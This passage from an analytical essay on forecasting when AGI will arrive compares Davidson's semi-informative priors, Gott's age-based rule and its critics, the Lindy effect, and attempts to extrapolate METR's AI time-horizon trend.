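| First-trial probability | Years of research needed for an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% |
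| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% |

Changing the start date has much less effect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts it to 0.2%, but only if an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the forecast was 3.1%.

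To narrow down the first-trial probability, Davidson turned to reference classes, which brings back the problem of choosing among them.

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
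| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, with fewer than one likely to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year | About 1/170 |

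Davidson estimates the chance of AGI in 1957 indirectly. For the first class, he judges how likely a serious field is to reach a central goal within a century and works backwards, so a 25% chance of success in 100 years gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. He considers this class the most relevant, but its 11 examples are all successes, so he had to guess how far to correct for fields that failed. The conjectures have the best data but, in his view, resemble AGI the least.

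From these four classes he settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He calls all the arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He also accepts that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range. If it did, he has counted the failures twice, and the range is too low.

### Counting researchers and computing power

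A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as it did with calendar-year trials. But he estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, which gives each calendar year about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. This increases the number of both past failures and future trials, and raises the forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

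He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. Computing had become about a hundred billion times cheaper since 1956, and spending on the largest systems was rising fast, so this definition puts a great many trials in the years before 2036. It also makes a late start date more plausible. If AGI needs at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, nobody could have built it until very recently, so the earlier decades of failure are no evidence about its difficulty.

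| Definition of a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson combined the three by giving each a starting weight of 30% and giving the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated the weights by Bayes's rule, which reduced the weight of versions that had made AGI likely before 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with cautious inputs giving 1% and aggressive inputs 18%. The central estimate rises to only 20% by 2100.

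Allowing for impossibility, as Haldane did, can leave a forecaster who started out more optimistic with a lower forecast than one who started out less so. Suppose a forecaster initially gives impossibility a 20% chance. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the yearly version's forecast for 2036 falls from 8.9% to 6.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it falls from 18% to 5.9%. The second drop is larger because someone who expected quick success, and has seen 64 years without it, should now think it 67% likely that the goal is impossible.

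This supports Davidson's main conclusion about the record of failure, that it rules out high confidence in an early arrival but gives little support to extreme doubt. People who put the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5% can't rely only on decades of failed research. They must also argue that, even in 1956, it was sensible to expect AGI to take many hundreds or thousands of years, which may be a defensible view.

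### Whether research is a series of equal trials

The formula treats every trial as having the same unknown chance of success, but research builds on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. In a discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the model worthless for this reason. The reader argued that early attempts at any invention have almost no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. For example, thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries without making an electric light bulb. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of a first trial or to give it a probability that governs all the later ones.

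Another reader replied that much invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and could have succeeded much earlier if he had happened to try carbonised cotton sooner. The critic answered that Edison's search was only the short final stage of a much longer effort, and that inventors had patented a working bulb about 40 years before.

Davidson anticipated the objection and replies to it at greatest length in the twelfth appendix to his report. There he drops the idea of trials and uses the formula to draw a curve that spreads probability over the total effort AGI might need. He argues that three things determine the height of that curve between 2020 and 2036: how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much the failures should change that view, and how fast effort is growing. He thinks other reasonable curves that agree on these three should give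 answers within a factor of two of his.

To check this, he built a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that early success is very unlikely. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. With two achievements, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rose to 6.9%. Making early success less likely moves probability into later years, including those just ahead. When the achievements had to happen in order, the yearly chances again came within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

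These versions agree because none of them includes information about how many steps remain, so as far as the forecaster knows, there might be only one. They stop agreeing once the forecaster knows the number. Davidson calculated that if three independent breakthroughs are still missing, and Laplace's rule applies to each, the chance by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%. His defence therefore works for a forecaster who can't tell how far the research has got. The critic is right that the model describes poorly how inventions happen, and anyone who can see which prerequisites are in place has better evidence than a count of years.

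Davidson did not test his method on past forecasts. He suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether the method would have been well calibrated on them. Without such a test, the main evidence for the method is that its answers look sensible, and Davidson chose the inputs partly to produce sensible answers.

### Six more years

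By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years of failure instead of 64, assuming that AGI does not arrive in the last weeks of the year. In the central case, this update lowers the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance over the next 16 years from 4.22% to 4.16%. The chance by 2036 drops to 2.6%, almost entirely because 10 years remain instead of 16. If the formula counts researcher-years, with the same 11% growth, the update lowers the chance for the next year from 0.54% to 0.52%.

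The formula would give the same 1/370 whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or had come within one step of AGI. Davidson designed it this way, asking what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know what any AI system could do. The version based on computing power accounts for larger systems, but not for whether they work better.

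Davidson's 2021 estimates left out how close existing AI systems were to AGI. He thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from it. He calculated that someone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AI systems have advanced greatly since then, so the same omission may now make the figures too low. He meant them as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence, and current AI forecasts rest mainly on the evidence he left out.

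## Predicting how long something will last from its age

Davidson's method requires a guess about how hard AGI looked in 1956. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that predicts how long something will last from its present age alone, so it needs no such guess. Forecasters can apply it to anything with a beginning and an end, including a period without AGI.

Gott thought of the rule in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. The physicist Carlton Caves quotes his account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott had no special reason to be there at that moment, so he treated his visit as coming at a random point in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. If it came at the start of that half, the eight years were a quarter of the Wall's life, and 24 years remained. If it came at the end, they were three quarters,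 and two years and eight months remained. The Wall fell 20 years later, within these limits. Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

### Gott's rule

Suppose something will last *T* years in total and someone comes across it at a moment that isn't special. Gott takes this to mean that the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the *T* years. He calls this the Copernican principle, by analogy with the discovery that the Earth has no special place in the universe.

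The chance of arriving in the first tenth of the thing's life is then 10%, and anyone who does so has a future at least nine times as long as the past still ahead. More generally, the chance of arriving in the first fraction *X* is *X*, and the future is then at least 1/*X* − 1 times as long as the past. Writing *Y* for this multiple gives Gott's rule:

probability of lasting at least *Y* times the present age longer = 1 ÷ (1 + *Y*)

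When *Y* is 1, the thing has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. For a 95% prediction, Gott excludes the first and last fortieths of the thing's life. If one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if one fortieth remains, it is 1/39 as long. So there is a 95% chance that the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age.

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The human spaceflight programme was 32 years old in 1993, so his 95% interval for how much longer it would last was 10 months to 1,248 years. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott argued from the programme's short history that people should settle Mars within 45 years, while they could still get there.

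He also tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway the day his *Nature* paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, he counted 295 who left office within the limits and 17 who did not, with one case undecided. This is a success rate of 94.55%, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100.

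Caves was not impressed, because anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. The interval for *Nature* itself, then 123 years old, ran from about three more years to 4,800. He thought it more revealing that the rule gives high chances to very long lives. For example, it gave *Nature* a one in five chance of publishing for more than another 492 years. If the journal instead faced a constant hazard rate, with an average life of 60 years, that chance would be about one in 3,600.

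### What changes when the age is known

Caves accepts one version of Gott's rule, which applies when many things of the same kind start at random times and someone picks one that is in progress without learning its age. Half of the things in progress are in the first half of their lives, however long such things usually last. More generally, the chance that the chosen thing's remaining life is at least *Y* times its age is 1 ÷ (1 + *Y*). But this version can't give a forecast in years, because that would require knowing the thing's age.

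Learning how old something is can change how likely each point in its lifespan is. Suppose someone knows that a timer always runs for 30 minutes, and finds it ticking but cannot see the dial. They can reasonably treat every point in the 30 minutes as equally likely. If they then see that 20 minutes have passed, they know that exactly ten remain. Gott's rule would still use the 20 minutes to give the timer an even chance of running for at least 20 more.

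Few cases are as clear-cut as the timer, so a forecaster usually has to start with a prior over total durations. Learning that something has lasted *t* years rules out every total shorter than *t* and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. For a woman turning 50, this means using only the deaths after 50 in a life table. Gott's rule would instead give her an even chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. Caves argues that once the age is known, the Copernican principle contributes nothing, because it is consistent with any prior over total durations.

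Gott also had a Bayesian derivation, which he adopted from one of his critics. It starts from a prior proportional to 1/*T*, which gives every doubling of *T* equal weight, as Jeffreys and Jaynes did for the square. Statisticians call such a prior scale-free because it favours no particular length of time. If a thing lasts *T* years, the chance of finding it at any particular age is also proportional to 1/*T*. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/*T*², from which Gott's rule follows.

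Caves found an omission in this argument. Suppose that equal numbers of shows open with one-month runs and ten-month runs, at random times through the year. On any night, about ten times as many of the long-running shows are playing, but only a tenth of those are in their first month. Someone who picks a show less than a month old is equally likely to have picked either kind, so its age is no evidence of which kind it is. Gott's derivation accounts for long-lived things seldom being observed early in their lives, but omits that they are also more likely to be in progress, which cancels the first effect.

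With that error corrected, the prior itself must be proportional to 1/*T*² to give Gott's rule. Under this prior, the chance that something lasts longer than *x* years is proportional to 1/*x*, so something that has reached any age has a 50% chance of reaching twice that age. In his second paper on the subject, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves concludes that this prior is right only for someone who can't identify any time scale for the thing, in its past or future.

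### The bet on six old dogs

To test whether Gott believed his predictions, Caves asked the staff and students of his physics department about their dogs, and in December 1999 he deposited a notarised list of 24 dogs with the department. Six were more than ten years old, and for each he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of doubling its age, so he should have expected to gain $3,000 from the six bets, with an 11% chance of losing money overall.

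Gott refused, telling Physics World, "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). He also objected that the bet was biased, saying that his formula should work for a dog picked at random, or for all 24 together, but not for the oldest ones, which are special by definition. He expected at least 22 of the 24 dogs to die within his 95% limits.

When Caves contacted the owners in 2008, all six old dogs had died. Each had been over ten and fewer than nine years had passed, so none had lived to twice its starting age and Caves would have won all six bets.

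Both men's predictions about the dogs can be right. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, considers guessing, in each year of every person's life, that they will live for as many more years as they have lived already. Half of the guesses are too low and half are too high, whatever the pattern of human lifespans. But they are poor guesses, because children have far more years ahead of them than behind them and old people have far fewer. Because these errors balance over the whole population, Gott's success with world leaders doesn't show that his rule is a good forecast for any one of them.

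Gott's objection to the bet therefore weakens his most famous predictions. He knew the age of the Berlin Wall when he made his forecast, and he knows the approximate age of our species, just as Caves knew the ages of the dogs. For our species, there is no larger group of similar forecasts over which the errors could balance out.

### Two geysers

Even so, it seems sensible to learn something from a thing's age. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland imagine a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers. A clock in front of one geyser shows that it has been erupting for ten minutes, and a clock in front of another shows ten years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second one stop. Monton and Kierland think this reaction is reasonable and that the visitor should expect the older geyser to last longer.

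The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that people with no data about how long something lasts should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that some data can't be obtained, and that people may still want an estimate while they look for the rest.

Monton and Kierland also dispute Caves's correction. Caves applied the scale-free prior to every process that has ever started, so he had to adjust it because long-lived processes are more likely to be in progress. But the visitor's ignorance could just as well concern the geysers now erupting. In that case a prior of 1/*T* already includes the adjustment, and Gott's derivation works. Caves also notes that a prior of 1/*T*² over everything that starts becomes 1/*T* over the things in progress. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about which group the scale-free prior should apply to. Monton and Kierland accept that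 rationality doesn't settle this.

Monton and Kierland concede much more about how often the rule applies. Someone who meets a couple married for one minute shouldn't give the marriage an even chance of ending within the next minute, because people already know something about how long marriages last. Gott advised against using the rule at weddings, since guests come specifically to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland still hold that greater age often justifies expecting a longer future, by an amount that depends on the prior. For some things, such as people past infancy, greater age justifies expecting a shorter one.

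### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have already lasted longer to have more time remaining. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians who were regulars at Lindy's delicatessen. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised it with the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and can be expected to stay in print for another forty.

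Ord points out that people use "Lindy effect" for several claims. The broad claim is that remaining life increases with age, and the narrow one is that it equals age. Even the broad claim requires the hazard rate to fall with age. A radioactive atom, by contrast, has a constant hazard rate. Its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same whether it formed an hour ago or a million years ago, so its age doesn't help predict how long it will last.

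The narrow claim requires the hazard rate to fall in a particular way. Suppose the chance of reaching a given multiple of one's present age is the same at every age. Something aged 10 that reaches 60 must first double its age to 20 and then triple it, so the chance of multiplying its age by six is the chance of doubling it times the chance of tripling it. Among smoothly falling functions, only powers behave this way, so the chance of multiplying one's age by *m* must be 1/*m*^α for some positive α. This is a power-law distribution. With a constant hazard rate, by contrast, the chance of survival halves after a fixed number of years, however old the thing is.

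| Exponent α | Chance of doubling present age | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71% | 3 times the age | Infinite |
| 1 (Gott's rule) | 50% | Equal to the age | Infinite |
| 2 | 25% | 0.41 times the age | Equal to the age |

The claim that a forty-year-old book can "expect" another forty years could refer to its median or its mean remaining life. These cannot both equal the age, so the two readings imply quite different distributions. Under Gott's rule, the median remaining life equals the age and the mean is infinite. For something aged 64, the years between ages 64 and 128 add about 44 years to the mean. The stretch from 128 to 256 is twice as long, but the thing is half as likely to be around for it, so it adds another 44 years, as does every further doubling. If nothing could last beyond 1,000 times its present age, the mean would be about 6.9 times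 the age, and with a limit of a million times it would be 13.8 times. The mean therefore depends on a limit that the forecaster has no data about, while the median stays at 64 years.

Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether the mean or the median remaining life is set equal to the age. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, applied the Lindy effect to signals from alien technology, which they assumed could last from one year to a billion years. If the mean remaining life equals the age, and signals start at a constant rate, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. If the median equals the age instead, their formula gives a 95% limit of about 350 million years.

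### An unknown but constant hazard rate

Ord's main argument is that the Lindy effect doesn't require things to get tougher as they survive, though people often explain it that way. The effect also appears when the hazard rate is constant, as long as the forecaster doesn't know the rate.

Suppose that a machine has a constant hazard rate of *k* per year. The chance that it lasts *t* years is e^(−*kt*). The forecaster doesn't know *k*, so they need a prior over it. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities that Sevilla and Erdil also use. Its simplest members give each hazard rate less weight than any lower one. Taking the member with a mean of 0.1 per year, the prior density is 10e^(−10*k*), and averaging over all the possible rates gives:

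chance of lasting *t* years = ∫ 10e^(−10*k*) × e^(−*kt*) d*k* = 10 ÷ (10 + *t*)

| Years survived | Chance of lasting this long | Estimated hazard rate per year | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10 years |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 20 years |
| 90 | 10% | 1% | 100 years |

The forecaster's estimate changes over the 90 years even though the machine does not. A machine with a high hazard rate would probably have failed by then, so survival is evidence that the rate is low. The median remaining life is always the age plus ten years. The ten years come from the prior and matter less as the machine gets older. A prior with a higher mean hazard rate would add fewer years, and Gott's rule is the limit in which the prior adds none.

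Ord uses a different prior, which treats all hazard rates between zero and some maximum as equally likely, and finds the same power law after a long enough time. The broad effect survives even if the hazard rate grows as a power of the machine's age. The effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life, which may be why human lifespans don't show it.

The effect also fades if the forecaster is certain that the hazard rate is above some minimum. For example, if the rate must be at least 1% a year, the median remaining life cannot exceed 69 years, however old the thing gets.

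### In the world and in our estimates

Ord distinguishes the Lindy effect in the world from the Lindy effect in our estimates. Many insects and frogs die young, and those that survive the early dangers have more life ahead of them, on average, than newborns do. Biologists can observe this by recording when the animals die. The effect can also arise in a mixed population. In a jar of different radioactive isotopes, the short-lived ones decay first, so the remaining atoms are increasingly long-lived ones, although no atom becomes more stable.

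When someone watches a sample of a single unidentified isotope, the Lindy effect appears only in their estimates. The half-life is fixed, but the longer the sample goes without a decay, the longer the half-life they should infer. No observation of the atoms could refute this kind of Lindy effect, so one can only ask whether the prior and the model that produced it were sensible.

Years without AGI don't make it any harder to build, and research during those years presumably makes it easier. But the years without success may still be a reason to think that the task was harder than it looked.

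### The same assumption as Laplace's rule

Gott's rule and Laplace's rule both give AGI an 80% chance of not arriving by 2036. Gott's calculation is 64/80, and Laplace's is 65/81 because it adds one virtual failure to both counts. Ord shows that Laplace's rule also leads to a power law with an exponent of 1, and *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* likewise finds that one of Gott's conclusions is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule. The two rules therefore express the same assumption about ignorance, so forecasters should count them once rather than treat their agreement as confirmation.

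Davidson's central case has the same form. With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is always:

(*b* + 64) ÷ (*b* + 80)

Here *b* is the number of years of research that, as seen in 1956, would have given an even chance of success. Gott's rule sets it to 0, Laplace's rule to 1 and Davidson's central case to 299. In the example of the machine, *b* corresponds to the ten years. Davidson's choice of *b* reflects a judgement about how difficult AGI is.

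Gott's rule adds nothing to the age, so its forecast also depends heavily on the chosen start date. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 would raise its forecast for 2036 from 20% to 44%, but would hardly change Davidson's central case. When a research effort has no clear beginning, the choice of start date can therefore determine the rule's forecast.

### Looking for a time scale

Caves suggests using Gott's rule only when the forecaster can't identify any length of time that affects when the thing is likely to end.

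In June 2008 Caves applied the test to the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1908. Gott's rule gave the team an even chance of going another 99 years without winning. If each of the 30 major-league teams had an equal chance of winning each year, the probability of such a long wait would be 3.5%. Caves didn't claim this calculation was correct, but he noted that players, managers and owners change many times in 99 years, so a bad team has many chances to become a good one.

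The Cubs won in 2016, the ninth season after the 99 years without a title. Under Gott's rule, the chance of a win by then was 8%, compared with 26% if all teams were equally likely to win. A first win in exactly that season was about three times as probable under equal chances as under Gott's rule, which is modest evidence for Caves's view. The result also fell within Gott's 95% interval of about 3 to 3,900 years.

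Gott accepts that better information gives better forecasts. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days, and the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. The constitutional limit of two terms, together with the chances of death, resignation and defeat, narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. All three intervals contained that figure, but the last was just over half as wide as the first.

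Gott still disagrees with Caves about things for which nobody has such records, like intelligent species. He says he uses the scale-free prior because he does not know the scale, not because he thinks there is none. This is a fair reason to start with the rule, but it stops applying once the forecaster has even a rough idea of the scale.

Several kinds of evidence could inform a prior for how long the world will go without AGI. The ambitious technologies in Davidson's first reference class that succeeded took a median of 75 years, and the time needed to reach a given amount of computing power depends on how fast its price falls. A forecaster who rejects all of this as irrelevant can keep the 20%, but the same assumption of ignorance, applied in 1957, gives AGI an even chance of arriving within a year. Anyone who finds that forecast absurd already has some idea of how long such a project takes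 and should include it in the prior.

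## Applying the age rule to trends in AI

Forecasters can apply Gott's rule to the rapid progress of AI as well as to the long wait for AGI. Scott Alexander applied it to AI progress in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to people who argue that AI progress may never reach a worrying level, because every exponential trend eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and gradually flattens.

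Alexander agrees that every such trend must end. An epidemic slows once most people have caught the disease, and the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit. But this doesn't tell anyone when a trend will flatten, and he gives examples of forecasters who expected it too early. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in some countries were about to level off, but they kept falling. The yearly *World Energy Outlook* made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander collected only mistakes, so his list can't show how often people call the end of a trend too early.

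### Seven more years

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Forecasters of AI understand some of the causes, such as the cost of data centres, but nobody knows why larger models keep working better or whether that will stop. He advises anyone who distrusts these partial explanations, and so treats AI as a black box, to use what he calls Lindy's Law. This is Gott's rule applied to the time since a trend last changed.

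He dates the trend from 2019, the usual starting point for the "scaling era", in which developers have improved AI largely by training ever bigger systems. In 2026 the trend was seven years old, so the median forecast is that it will last another seven, until 2033. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7 ÷ (7 + 2), or 78%.

Alexander uses the result mainly to assign the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who says AI will stop short of some alarming level should either explain what will stop it, with figures for things like data-centre growth, or say why they reject the rule's answer.

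### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each AI model, it fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans need. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which models usually finish several times faster than people do.

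In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave shorter doubling times for the latest models. METR used more tasks to revise its figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate.

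| Estimate published | Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days |
| August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Latest rate | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. Other choices affect the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were less reliable, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too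 low.

### A forecast that the curve had already turned

Alexander ranked *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (early 2026) first among the premature forecasts he listed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani used METR's data to fit a sigmoid to the horizons and release dates of the 15 models that had each led the field when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

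Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from later training to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. They also proved that multiplying several staggered sigmoids can produce roughly exponential growth until the last one flattens. If AI has progressed this way, the exponential will continue only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

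The simple sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this is weaker evidence than it looks. They tested each curve on the data used to fit it, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter to adjust. METR also fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for short and long horizons. But the comparison used the horizons themselves, so errors on the last few models far outweigh the rest.

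A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's time horizons at the time were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 138 minutes for one released that August, so this sigmoid's inflection in June implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR had already published a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15.

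The gap soon widened. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). METR first estimated the time horizon of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 14.5 hours. It then corrected a mistake in its method. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and brought Opus 4.6 down to about 12 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, public models reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

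Even forecasters who expected fast progress have underestimated it. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that predictions made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

METR had avoided fitting a sigmoid because the early part of the curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. After Opus 4.6 appeared, the blogger akimakimov refitted the curve in *AGI Progress Journal* and got a possible ceiling of about 410 hours, around a hundred times the one implied a few weeks earlier.

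The episode supports Alexander's point that it is hard to tell from a trend's shape when it will end. It is much weaker evidence for his rule, because anyone who assumed that the trend would continue would have done as well. In early 2026 the rule gave a seven-year-old trend about a seven in eight chance of lasting another year. Ge and colleagues also claimed less than their critics suggest. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast.

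### Waiting for a new paradigm

Ge and colleagues left open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning would arrive. Alexander took up a similar question in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applying the rule to the time between breakthroughs. He was answering people who say that AGI must be far away because large language models can never become AGI and some new approach will be necessary.

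Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If AGI needs an advance of that size, the rule gives a median wait of nine more years. If it needs one as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is sixteen. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the advance comes within a third of the median wait, which is three years for a transformer-sized advance and about five for one the size of deep learning. Alexander points out that many people who think language models will be enough also expect AGI in three to five years. So even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take an early arrival seriously.

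He considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first. He replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which has tended to keep the intervals between advances about the same, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. He also expects companies to exploit a new paradigm quickly, because they have already built the computing power it would need.

The rule could at best estimate when the next advance as important as the transformer will arrive, and that advance might not be the one AGI requires. If AGI requires two such advances, the wait is longer. The estimate also depends on which past advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with step-by-step reasoning in 2024, so someone who thinks AGI needs one more advance of that size would get a median wait of only two years.

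### When a trend ends

Everyone could recognise the end of the Berlin Wall, but it is less clear what would count as the end of a trend. Alexander's version of the rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape to predict when it will change again. But METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to less than four. If that counts as a change, the 2019 trend has already ended and a younger one has replaced it. If it doesn't, the rule needs a threshold for how large a change must be to count.

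The choice of scale matters too. METR's horizons lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale but curve upwards on an ordinary scale of hours. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that most benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's scale has a real unit, human working time, but going from one hour to two may not be as big a step as going from 16 to 32.

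A forecaster who applies the rule to "AI progress" also has to choose a trend, either progress on coding tasks with checkable answers or progress on the work that research depends on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how well models did real work inside the two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR's own November tests included some tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*,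 2026).

### Which start date, and which direction

Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary. There is a good case for an earlier one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, and many people date the boom from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. There is also a case for 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most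 informative.

| Start date | What began then | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The deep-learning boom | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| 2019 | The scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2025 | The latest, faster progress | 1 year | 67% | 2027 |

The chance of an end within two years therefore varies by a factor of five between dates that are all defensible.

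Ge and colleagues would also have reason to choose 2025, since their sigmoid turned in June of that year. They thought progress had begun to slow, while METR thought it had sped up, but the rule would give both the same 67%, because it estimates only how long the present pattern will last, not what comes next. So Alexander's 22% includes the chance that AI progress accelerates within two years as well as the chance that it stalls, and METR's recent doubling times have mostly moved toward acceleration.

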